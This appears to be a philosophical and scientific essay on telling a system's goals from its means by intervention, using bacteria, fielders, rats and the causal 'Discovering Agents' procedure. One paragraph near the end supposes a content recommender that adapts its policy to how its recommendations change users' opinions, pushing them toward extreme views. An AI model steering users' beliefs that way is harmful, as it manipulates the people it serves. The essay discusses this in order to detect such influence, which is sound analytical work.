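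We can rule out a goal as what a behaviour is steering toward if the behaviour makes no difference to whether the goal is achieved. Suppose a cat that likes cream is crouching at a mouse hole. Crouching there affects whether it catches a mouse, because it would be too late from the far side of the room. It doesn't affect whether the cat gets the cream, which will still be there when the cat walks over. So the cat's present behaviour isn't steering toward cream. However, the same test can't distinguish catching a mouse from catching any small animal that comes out of the hole. To separate those goals, someone would have to send out something other than a mouse, and then vary its size, smell and movement.

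Tugby shows that other cases are harder to repair. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, which it much prefers. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but it would not catch one if it came, because the offer of salmon would end its interest in mice. Philosophers call such an interference a "fink", after a device imagined by C. B. Martin that cuts the power to a live wire the instant anything touches it. David Lewis designed a remedy for dispositions such as fragility, which is to consider only cases in which the object keeps the relevant inner properties long enough to respond. For the cat, this means holding its psychological state fixed, and to do that an experimenter would need to know a good deal about its psychology.

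Other interferences don't change the system's inner state. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that aims to kill its victims but only ever wounds them, perhaps because unusual shadows in its habitat disorientate it. Every counterfactual within that habitat suggests that the goal is to wound. Woodfield considered adding a condition to the definition of goal-directedness, that no obstacles are present. Tugby objects that nobody could list every obstacle, and that defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome would make the definition trivially true. This objection is serious for a definition, which has to cover every case, but less so for an experimenter, who can move the bird to a field without the shadows and report what happens there.

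The missing object was a particular problem for the 1943 account. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some point, and there are no signals from an absent mouse. Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require them, because the conditions it covers can include nights when a mouse does emerge.

Hill and colleagues argue that animals and their parts respond to markers, physical signs of the things that matter to them, and not directly to the things themselves. This would explain how behaviour can continue when its object is absent. In experiments they cite, toads approached rectangles that moved parallel to their longest side, although no prey was present. Blood platelets begin a clot when they meet a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein exposed by injury to a blood vessel. If the same sequence appears on a fatty deposit in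 an uninjured artery, a clot forms there and may block it. Hill and colleagues regard this as a mistake because the marker is present without an injury.

This explains the cat's wait well enough, since the smell of mice would keep it at the hole whether or not a mouse was inside, but it does not identify the goal. Hill and colleagues define a marker relative to an organism, an environment and a goal *G*, so anyone who applies the definition must already know *G*. If the platelets' goal is to prevent blood loss, the blocked artery is a mistake. If their goal is to form a clot wherever the amino acid sequence appears, they have succeeded, and this goal fits what they do in both situations.

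The same problem arises in an argument about autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel's theory would have to count destroying the body as the goal of the attack. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the body's cells carry markers indistinguishable from those on the infectious agents. Their description is surely more useful to a doctor, but it relies on their starting assumption that organisms have survival goals, such as fighting infection, and not on any difference in what the immune system does in the two cases.

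Learning can provide evidence about which goal an organism pursues. The worm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria and finds them by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Hill and colleagues cite a study in which worms approached such bacteria at first but began to avoid the smell after experience with them. If the worms had pursued the smell for its own sake, they would have had no reason to change.

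## Experiments that separate goals which normally coincide

An experimenter does not have to wait for an animal to learn from its mistakes. She can separate the candidate goals herself, and William Powers, an American control theorist, devised a standard procedure for doing so, the test for the controlled variable. A controlled variable is a quantity that a system holds near some value by acting against disturbances to it. Powers thought that organisms act in order to control what they perceive, so that explaining behaviour largely means finding out which perceptions they control. His test has six steps:

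1. Propose a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Disturb it.
3. Work out how far the disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
4. Measure how far the variable actually moves.
5. If it moves much less than expected, check that the system's own action made the difference.
6. If it moves about as far as expected, or if something else held it in place, revise the proposal and start again.

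Powers demonstrated the idea with two rubber bands knotted together. A demonstrator holds one end, and a volunteer holds the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot. Suppose an onlooker does not know what the volunteer is trying to do. The bands are equally stiff, and the demonstrator moves his hand 10 centimetres to the left. The volunteer responds by moving hers 9.2 centimetres to the right. The onlooker tries three proposals:

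| Proposed variable | Expected change if the volunteer keeps still | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the knot | 5 cm to the left | 0.4 cm to the left |
| Midpoint between the hands | 5 cm to the left | 0.4 cm to the left |
| Distance between the hands | 10 cm longer | 19.2 cm longer |

The volunteer is clearly not holding the distance between the hands constant, since her action nearly doubles the change in that distance. The other two proposals both pass this test, because with equal bands the knot is always at the midpoint between the hands. To separate them, the onlooker can give the volunteer a band twice as stiff as the demonstrator's. When he moves 10 centimetres to the left, she must move 5 centimetres to the right to keep the knot still, but 10 to keep the midpoint still.

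The fifth step is necessary because a knot pinned to the table would also hardly move. The onlooker can clamp the volunteer's hand and see whether the knot now moves the full distance, which is the same check as Sommerhoff's mismatched pairs. The onlooker can also cover the knot, since the volunteer cannot correct an error she cannot see.

The test requires less to be specified in advance than Sommerhoff's definition does, because someone has to propose a variable but not its value. If the volunteer were holding the knot two centimetres to the left of the dot, the measurements would show it. They would also show why correlations can mislead. According to The Psychologist, Powers's theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between a well-controlled input and the system's output. An onlooker who looked for the best predictor of the volunteer's movements would pick the demonstrator's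 hand and overlook the knot, because the knot barely moves.

Even a careful series of disturbances can fail to separate a variable from some function of it. While the volunteer sits still, the angle that the gap between knot and dot takes up at her eye grows and shrinks with the gap itself. The experimenter would have to move her chair to find out whether she was controlling the gap or the angle.

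### Bacteria and sugar they cannot use

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward certain sugars and amino acids, many of which it can use as food. Watching it swim cannot show whether it is steering toward the chemical or the nourishment. Julius Adler's *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), much of which Lecuit reprints in *Cellular Motility*, separated the two. At the time, many biologists believed that bacteria sense the energy they get from a chemical, but Adler thought they might detect the chemical itself.

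He filled a glass tube 0.2 millimetres wide with a solution of one chemical and pushed it into a drop of liquid containing the bacteria. After an hour at 30°C he washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. About 3,000 bacteria entered a tube without attractant, and he subtracted that number from each count.

Adler first looked for food that did not attract. *E. coli* could live on any of eleven chemicals he tried, doubling its numbers every one to three hours, but some of the chemicals attracted it far more than others. At the best concentration, glucose drew about 187,000 bacteria into the tube, while glycerol drew only the usual 3,000. The amino acid serine drew about 194,000. The bacteria convert serine into pyruvate, which they readily burn for energy, so pyruvate should also have attracted them if they were sensing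 energy, but it did not.

Adler then tested whether bacteria would swim toward a chemical they could not use as food. One mutant strain had a defect in each of three genes that the bacteria need to use the sugar galactose, and another strain lacked those genes altogether. Both still gathered strongly in tubes of galactose, which Adler had purified in case traces of glucose were attracting them. Other mutants could use a particular chemical normally but no longer swam toward it.

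In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a history of the field, Adler's former student Hazelbauer (2012) adds that some of the mutants could not even concentrate the sugar inside the cell. Adler also found that the bacteria were attracted to analogues of galactose, molecules with a similar structure that they cannot digest. So the experiments showed that the attraction to galactose did not depend on the energy the cell gets from the sugar, the products it makes from it, or the rate at which it takes the sugar in.

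The experiments left two candidates for what the cell pursues, the concentration of galactose in the water and the share of the cell's galactose-binding protein that is carrying a molecule. In the simplest model of binding, the share is *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the concentration and *K* is the concentration at which half the protein is occupied. The two rise and fall together, but at different rates. Doubling the concentration from *K* to 2*K* raises the share from 50 to 67 per cent, while doubling it from 100*K* to 200*K* raises it only from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent. The cell's attraction to the analogues already favours the second candidate, since an analogue can occupy the protein when there is no galactose in the water. But the occupied protein acts on a receptor, the receptor lowers the activity of an enzyme inside the cell, and the enzyme affects how the cell swims. Changing the chemicals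 outside the cell will not easily separate these stages, because each follows from the one before.

Adler's experiment also falls short of the full test for a controlled variable. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction, and it tumbles less often when conditions have improved over the past few seconds. It therefore climbs toward higher concentrations of an attractant rather than holding the concentration at a fixed value. Adler compared where the cells ended up but did not measure how far they opposed a disturbance. His comparison shows which differences between chemicals affect the cells' movement, but it does not identify a concentration that they act to maintain.

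His conclusion about food does not extend to all bacteria. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews work on the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* in which similar tests gave the opposite result. Analogues that this bacterium cannot digest do not attract it. If an experimenter blocks its ability to use one chemical, it stops swimming toward that chemical but still swims toward others. It also ignores an attractant when it already has something else to live on. Biologists call this energy taxis. *The Molecular Mechanism of Nitrate Chemotaxis via Direct Ligand Binding* explains that the cell senses the consequences of using a chemical, not the chemical itself.

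Even *E. coli* sometimes responds to whether a chemical benefits it. Egbert and colleagues report that Igor Zhulin and others later saw it swim toward glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler had used, apparently contradicting his result. It also swims toward oxygen only if it can use it. According to *Negative chemotaxis of Ligilactobacillus agilis BKN88 against gut-derived substances*, the cell monitors its energy supply through two receptors, Aer and Tsr. Tsr also binds serine, so one protein responds both to a particular food and to the cell's energy supply. Adler's finding that *E. coli* does not need to benefit from galactose to swim toward it therefore doesn't rule out that benefit steers the cell in other cases.

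### What a catcher keeps constant

Several explanations of how a baseball outfielder runs to catch a high ball predict much the same path. Brown University (2010) describes the three that its researchers set out to compare. The fielder may use an unconscious model of physics to calculate where the ball will land, run so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line, or run so as to cancel the ball's optical acceleration, a rule first published in 1968.

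The last rule concerns the tangent of the angle at which she looks up at the ball, which is its height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her. Suppose a ball flies toward her at 10 metres per second and stays in the air for four seconds. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, and no air resistance, the tangent changes as follows if she stands still:

| Where she stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
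|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m too far forward | 0.60 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Where the ball will land | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 m too far back | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If she is in the right place, the tangent rises by the same amount each second. If the rise speeds up, the ball will pass over her and she should run back. If it slows down, the ball will fall short and she should run forward. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* states the same rule in terms of how the ball's image moves on an imaginary screen in front of her. She can follow the rule without knowing the ball's speed, its distance or the strength of gravity.

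Fink, Foo and Warren changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight to separate the three accounts (*Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, 2009). Eight baseball players and four softball players from Brown University's teams wore headsets and chased virtual balls around a space 40 feet square, and some of the balls followed physically impossible paths (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010).

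A fielder who had already calculated the landing point would keep running toward it after the ball's vertical motion changed. A fielder keeping the ball's image on a straight line would have to adjust both her sideways running and her speed forward or back, because a change in vertical motion alone would bend the line. A fielder cancelling optical acceleration would need to adjust only her speed forward or back. The players moved as this last account predicts.

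McLeod, Reed and colleagues (2008) had already carried out a similar test, closer to Powers's procedure, in *How soccer players head the ball*. They straightened the path of a virtual football in mid-flight, which abruptly changed how fast the player's gaze was rising. The players then adjusted their speed in whichever direction brought that rate back toward its earlier value, opposing the disturbance.

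These results are still consistent with more than one rule. McLeod, Reed and Dienes propose that the fielder only has to keep the angle of her gaze rising ever more slowly. In the table, the fielder who stands in the right place does this, as her gaze rises to 27, 45 and 56 degrees. The fielder who is too far back also does it for those three seconds, at 23, 39 and 45 degrees. A steadily rising tangent is therefore a stricter requirement than an angle that rises ever more slowly, although both usually produce a catch. McLeod, Reed and Dienes found that a simulated fielder who followed their rule took paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders. This supports their rule only against rules that would have produced different paths. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* lists a similar pair of rules for running sideways, in which fielders may keep either the ball's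 bearing or its rate of change constant.

Prediction may also still be a viable explanation. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) changed the strength of gravity. A fielder who follows the optical acceleration rule needs no estimate of gravity, but one who predicts the flight and assumes normal gravity will make a predictable mistake. For example, if gravity is 10 per cent weaker than normal and a ball stays up for 3.5 seconds, she will judge from its initial upward speed that it will come down after 3.15 seconds.

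Aguado and López-Moliner analysed data from eleven people, who each completed 900 trials in virtual reality, with gravity and the size of the ball at their normal values or 10 per cent above or below them. The participants' paths and timing fitted a model in which a person predicts the landing point and keeps updating the prediction while running. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it had landed, which may have encouraged them to predict. However, the analysis of their running direction used only data from before the ball disappeared.

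The two virtual-reality studies conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment ruled out the rival hypotheses that its own perturbation could distinguish. Fink and colleagues changed the ball's flight, and their result is strong evidence against the hypothesis that fielders predict the landing spot once and then run to it. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis that fielders keep revising their prediction, since such fielders could also have responded to the change.

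None of this suggests that outfielders want a steady tangent for its own sake. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses an approach that models catching as optimal feedback control. Such a model starts with an objective, such as reaching the ball, and works out how best to act on uncertain information as it arrives. A rule about what the fielder sees could follow from that objective, in which case the fielder controls the variable as a means of catching the ball. The mid-flight perturbations were not designed to test this, since they changed the ball's flight but not the player's reason to catch it.

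### Rats and food that has lost its value

Psychologists who study learning change an animal's reason for acting. A rat that has learnt to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food. Or training may have created a habit, so that the rat presses whenever it sees the lever, regardless of what follows. Both explanations fit the rat's behaviour during training equally well, because the rat sees the lever and wants the food the whole time.

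In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever to get the food it delivers. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind regardless of what the rats did. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones, until the rats would no longer eat the pellets that had been followed by illness. When the lever returned, it delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn afresh that pressing led to food they now disliked. Rats that had turned against the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had turned against the free ones.

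If the rats had pressed the lever purely out of habit, the two groups would have behaved alike, since both had practised the same action and both had been ill. The experiment is therefore evidence against the lever press being an end in itself. The rats might still have been seeking either the pellet's pleasant taste or food that is safe to eat, because illness would make them avoid the pellet in both cases. However, Adams found in 1982 that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the food had lost its value, so the same action can apparently begin as the pursuit of food and become a habit.

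As Okasha explains, Dickinson later proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which experimenters test by devaluing the food. It must also be sensitive to the causal link between action and outcome, so if food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this. The second criterion rules out an animal that meets the first by moving toward anything it associates with good food, without registering what its own action contributes.

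Dickinson uses "goal-directed" to mean behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying toward a light would not qualify, although many philosophers and biologists who wrote about steering would have said it had a goal. Okasha thinks the second criterion, that the animal can learn new causal links, is too strict even for Dickinson's purpose, because an animal might act on simple beliefs and desires without that ability. He prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible that no other explanation is feasible, and admits that this is vaguer.

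The bacteria show why the first criterion would not be enough alone. Blocking *A. brasilense*'s ability to use a chemical resembles devaluing a rat's food, and the bacterium responds by no longer approaching that chemical. It seems to meet the first criterion, at least in outward behaviour, but few people would credit it with a desire. Adler's galactose mutants would fail the criterion, as they swim toward a sugar that is worthless to them. Comparing them with the rats is a little unfair, though, because the rats had eaten the pellets and felt ill, while the mutants had no experience from which they could have learned that galactose was useless.

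### Food or the sign of food

All of Adler's results, including those with the mutants, fit two descriptions of the bacterium's goal, and counting more bacteria will not decide between them. One is that the goal is to reach galactose, or to have more of its binding protein occupied. The other is that Adler found only the cue, and the goal is still food, because natural selection favoured this behaviour as a way of finding food.

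On the first view, a system's goal is whatever it keeps steering toward. A mutant cell that gets no nourishment from galactose still swims up the gradient, but a cell that cannot detect galactose does not, even though the sugar would feed it. Wright likewise called light the plankton's goal and oxygen the function of their behaviour. With this distinction, a biologist can say that the first mutant reaches its goal but gains nothing from it. An experimenter can also identify the goal quickly, without knowing anything about the species' past.

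However, if the sign that guides behaviour is always the goal, then no organism ever seeks food, because organisms can respond to nourishment only through some sign of it. Nor can a false sign ever mislead an organism. Hill and colleagues would treat useless galactose as a misleading marker, like the toads' rectangles. Similarly, the catchers in virtual reality ran after an image of a ball when there was no ball in the room. Nobody would conclude from this that an outfielder's goal in an ordinary match is to see a certain image.

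A defender of the first view could answer that we have other evidence about outfielders. They would lose interest in a match played with images if they discovered the trick, unless they had agreed to take part in an experiment. The rats changed their behaviour when the food lost its value. In each case, a further perturbation shows that the system cares about more than the cue, so the original idea survives if we consider a wider range of circumstances. The wider range makes no difference for *E. coli* and galactose because, as far as Adler's evidence goes, a mutant cell would swim toward the sugar for its whole life.

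The result might well be different over many generations. If galactose became useless to a population of *E. coli*, selection would no longer preserve the cells' ability to find it, and would tend to remove that ability if it lowered their fitness. Galactose-seeking depends on nourishment over this longer period, which is a reason to say that it is *for* nourishment. But only the population changes, not any single cell, so this is an odd reason to attribute the goal to the cell. It is also hard to attribute the goal to selection because, as Okasha notes, accepting Darwinism means rejecting the idea that evolution itself aims at anything.

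Defining goals by selection also separates them from present behaviour. If a laboratory assembled a cell from individual molecules and it happened to be identical to one of Adler's mutants, the two would behave alike under every perturbation. But the mutant's ancestors survived partly by finding food, and the new cell has no ancestors. If selection sets the goal, only the mutant is seeking food, and no experiment on the two cells could reveal the difference. This is not a problem for a biologist who wants to know why galactose receptors exist, but it makes the selected benefit useless for predicting what a given cell will do next.

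The two views are more similar for energy taxis. Egbert and colleagues simulated a cell that has no food sensors. Its metabolism makes a catalyst, and the more catalyst the cell contains, the more often it tumbles, so it tends to stay where it is well fed. Here the cue is part of the process of feeding. The two views still differ, because a substance that had the catalyst's effect on tumbling but did not help the metabolism would keep the cell in one place while it starved.

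## Causal experiments that tell ends from means

To show that a fielder steadies her view of the ball only as a means of catching it, an experimenter would have to change the task so that steadying her view no longer helped her catch the ball, then see whether she still did it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of experiment into a general procedure for drawing a diagram that marks which variables a system chooses, which it pursues for their own sake, and which it merely uses.

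Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and say that an agent's outputs are "moved by reasons". For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would probably change that price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may reduce the flow as well as a plug made for the purpose, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

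They also use the rock as one objection to the simplicity test of Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg. That test uses only actual behaviour, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. It also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal can describe the choice more briefly than the choice itself. A test that changes the system's surroundings can work in both cases.

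### Two kinds of intervention

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square.

A causal graph of this situation has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from choice to position and another from position to cheese. Each arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second even if everything else in the graph stays fixed.

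Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these three variables, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the probability of slipping. The mechanism of getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy. Causal modelers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing the ice, for example, would not change where the cheese is. A policy is an exception, because a mouse that learns about new ice may choose differently. Arrows between mechanisms represent such responses.

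An experimenter can intervene on the ordinary variables or on the mechanisms. Suppose the mouse plays this game many times and can learn only from earlier rounds. If the experimenter moves the mouse to the left-hand square in one round, she changes its position but not how slipping works, and the mouse cannot adapt its policy to the move. If she changes the ice in every round, the mouse can find out and adjust. This is a mechanism intervention, and she measures its effect by watching what the mouse does once it has finished learning. The same physical act can be either kind of intervention, depending on whether the mouse can learn about it. For example, moving the cheese permanently is a mechanism intervention, but moving it once without warning is an intervention on a variable.

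Some of the earlier experiments were mechanism interventions in this sense. When the onlooker gave Powers's volunteer a stiffer rubber band, he changed how far her hand moved the knot, and she could adapt because she could see the knot. Wright's lamp, by contrast, changed the light around the plankton but not how sinking affected that light.

### The mouse on the ice

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it can slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Choosing right therefore succeeds with probability 0.70 and choosing left with probability 0.30. In general, if *p* is the probability that the mouse goes where it chose and *q* is the probability that the cheese is on the right, choosing right succeeds with probability

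*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* is 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left. If she puts the cheese back and reverses the slipping so that *p* is 0.25, the probability is again 0.30, and the mouse should again switch. Its policy responds both to how its choice affects its position and to how its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

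This does not yet show that cheese is all the mouse wants. The table compares it with three other mice. One always turns right, one wants to be in the right-hand square, and one wants the cheese but also likes the right-hand square a fifth as much.

| Slipping | Cheese | Always turns right | Wants the right-hand square | Wants only cheese | Wants cheese and slightly prefers the right-hand square |
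|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mostly right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Normal | Mostly left | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| Reversed | Mostly right | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Reversed | Mostly left | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Normal | Half the time in either square | Right | Right | No preference | Right |
| Reversed | Half the time in either square | Right | Left | No preference | Left |

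The first four rows rule out the mouse that always turns right and the mouse that wants only the right-hand square. They cannot distinguish the last two mice, because the cheese always outweighs the slight preference. For example, with normal slipping and the cheese mostly on the left, choosing left is worth 0.70 for the cheese and 0.05 for the square, while choosing right is worth 0.30 and 0.15.

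To tell these two apart, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of position, so that the mouse gets it half the time wherever it ends up. The mouse that wants only cheese then gains nothing from either choice, so changing the ice gives it no reason to change its policy. The other mouse still switches when the experimenter reverses the slipping, because position is partly an end for it and not only a means to cheese. Adams and Dickinson reasoned similarly when they devalued their rats' food.

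### Terminal edges and the two algorithms

Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define a terminal edge, an arrow between two mechanisms that marks something pursued for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V* is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s after an experimenter has made everything that *W* directly affects independent of *W*.
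2. *V*'s mechanism no longer responds to *W*'s after she has made everything that *V* directly affects independent of *V*.

The first condition checks that *W* is an end. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy passes because nothing else in the graph depends on getting the cheese. If the mouse wants only cheese, the arrow from the ice fails. The second condition checks that *V* responds for the sake of its effects. The mouse passes because it would have no reason to adapt to anything if its choice no longer affected its position. A road surface fails because it softens in a hotter climate whether or not any traffic uses the road.

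The experimenter has to break these links in a way that the mouse can learn about. If the mouse had not learned that position no longer mattered, it would keep adapting to the ice, and position would look like an end rather than a means.

The first algorithm finds the arrows by taking two variables at a time, holding all the others fixed, changing one and checking whether the other responds. It does this for both the ordinary variables and the mechanisms, then applies the two conditions to every arrow between mechanisms. The second algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out. A utility is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. All other variables are chance variables. For the mouse that wants only cheese, the choice is a decision,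 the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable.

Even this small world has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues note that faster search methods exist and that experiments are easiest to run in software. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of the algorithm's developers, calls the algorithm "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice".

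A causal test can still be useful as a thought experiment. Some researchers worry that systems that recommend content push people toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In an ordinary causal graph of this design, the system gains no reward by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people reacted differently to recommended content. If the model was built from past users' clicks, it would change too, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations change people, which they regard as a sign of goal-directed influence. If the model came from a source unaffected by those reactions, the policy would stay the same. The ordinary graph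 is the same for both systems, so it cannot show which of them has been built safely.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the two algorithms recover the correct graph if five assumptions hold:

1. Causal paths from decisions to utilities link all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one group, which contains at least one of each and does not overlap or connect with another agent's.
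2. After any mechanism interventions, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, given what the other agents do.
3. Each agent breaks ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way she likes.

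The proof uses these assumptions to show that the experiments identify every end as an end and no means as one. To detect an end, the experimenter sets the utility to 1 if the agent chooses one option and 0 if it chooses the other, so the agent must choose the first. She then inverts the last link, and the agent must switch. To check a means, she cuts it off from everything it affects. Changing its mechanism can no longer alter the agent's expected utility, so the agent has no reason to change its policy, and the rule about ties prevents it from changing arbitrarily.

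Both halves of the proof depend on the second assumption, which requires the mouse to choose optimally after every combination of changes the experimenter could make, including changes unlike any it has met before. Being good at finding cheese on ordinary ice is not enough. If the mouse fails to switch when she inverts a link, the algorithms may miss a real end. If it keeps adapting to the ice out of habit after position has stopped mattering, like the overtrained rats with their lever, the algorithms may label position as an end.

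The opening argument depends on the premise that behaviour in changed circumstances shows a system's objective and not an error. Theorem 1 assumes there are no errors, so it cannot help decide whether a surprising response is a mistake or evidence of another objective.

Kenton and colleagues also list weaker, more realistic conditions under which the procedure will find every decision. The model must include the agent's utility or a step on the way to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Some available intervention must change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond. Under these conditions, however, the procedure may also mislabel other variables as decisions. Since the second algorithm labels decisions and utilities in pairs, such a mistake can also create a false end, the error an experimenter most needs to avoid when telling ends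 from means.

### An end relative to the chosen variables

If all five assumptions hold, the experimenter learns which variables in her model the agent pursues for their own sake, but not whether she has included the right variables.

Suppose she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's choices and positions. When she reverses the slipping, the mouse changes its choice. Position affects nothing else in her graph, so the arrow is terminal, and the algorithm labels position as the mouse's utility. Kenton and colleagues state that, in general, if the true utility is missing but some of its direct causes are present, the algorithm labels those causes as utilities. If the true decision is missing, the algorithm labels its direct effects as decisions.

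They illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the end |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
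| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable. We might well say that a designer chose a blueprint in order to get a certain thermometer. But some descriptions are better for prediction than others. If everyone started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would change the blueprint, and someone using the last model couldn't explain why. If someone moved the cheese to the left, an experimenter who had omitted it from the model would still expect the mouse to go right. A failed prediction can reveal that a variable is missing, but successful predictions can't show that the model is complete, however many there are.

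Adding variables can also reclassify an end as a means. The experimenter might add nourishment as an effect of getting the cheese. If the mouse learnt that the cheese no longer nourished it and then stopped caring where the cheese was, the cheese would be a means to nourishment. Someone else could then add survival as an effect of nourishment. This is the earlier problem of choosing a goal from a long causal chain. The procedure helps wherever the experimenter can break a link and the mouse can learn that it is broken.

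The procedure does not help in the same way when one goal is a broader version of another. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one variable excludes a value of another. "Gets cheese" and "gets food" break this rule, because a mouse cannot get cheese without getting food. The graph therefore should not include both, and there is no causal link between them to cut. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese in particular, the experimenter would need a single variable with values such as cheese, bread and nothing, and would have to see which values the mouse prefers.

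The graph would not record those preferences, because a terminal edge shows that the mouse cares about a variable but not which value the mouse wants it to have. A mouse that disliked cheese would choose the opposite side in each of the first four rows of the table but produce exactly the same arrows. Anyone who looked at the choices could tell the two mice apart. Working out how much a system values each outcome is a further problem, which researchers usually treat as recovering a reward function.

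The ends that the procedure finds also depend on how finely the modeller divides the system. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, engineers sometimes divide the system into an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here, and neither has reward as its end. The actor's end is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's end is an accurate estimate. A coarser model without these internal parts has a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues think it would be a mistake to look only at the critic and conclude that the system is not trying to affect the world.

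### Why the link has to be broken

A measure from the 2024 paper by MacDermott and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell ends from means without mechanism interventions. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing some variable than by guessing at random. Their version of the mouse example has no ice, and the mouse can see which side the cheese is on. A mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

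MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an end only through some means, it scores at least as highly for the means as for the end. On this measure, the mouse on the ice would score at least as highly for its position as for the cheese. They draw the encouraging conclusion that nobody needs to look far into the future for evidence that a system is pursuing some goal. But the theorem also means that a high score cannot show that a variable is the final goal.

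The measure can also favour a goal that is too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues worked out the best policy for reaching a goal region in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the policy's score for the reward it was actually maximising fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while its score for the best-fitting reward they could find stayed at around 34 or 35. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so it looked as if it was pursuing only those squares. Blocking them could test this, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from goals that fit only under the usual conditions.

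MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the procedure in *Discovering Agents* because it never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their mouse example, the algorithm finds no agent if the modeller draws only ordinary variables, but finds one if she adds mechanism variables, although they regard the two drawings as essentially the same model. The second drawing does seem to contain more information, since the first does not show what the mouse would do if it could learn that the world worked differently. But someone still has to decide which changes in a system count as changes of policy, and for a trained system that decision determines whether it has any ends at all.

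### Whose objective is it?

Even when the procedure identifies an end correctly, it can assign that end to the wrong agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person without being told what she wants, and tries to infer her preferences from what she does. The two share a utility, and terminal edges connect it to all of their decisions, so the second algorithm treats them as one agent. The example violates the first assumption of the theorem, and Kenton and colleagues hope to correct the mistake in later work. The mistake is fairly harmless for someone who only wants to know which objective is being pursued.

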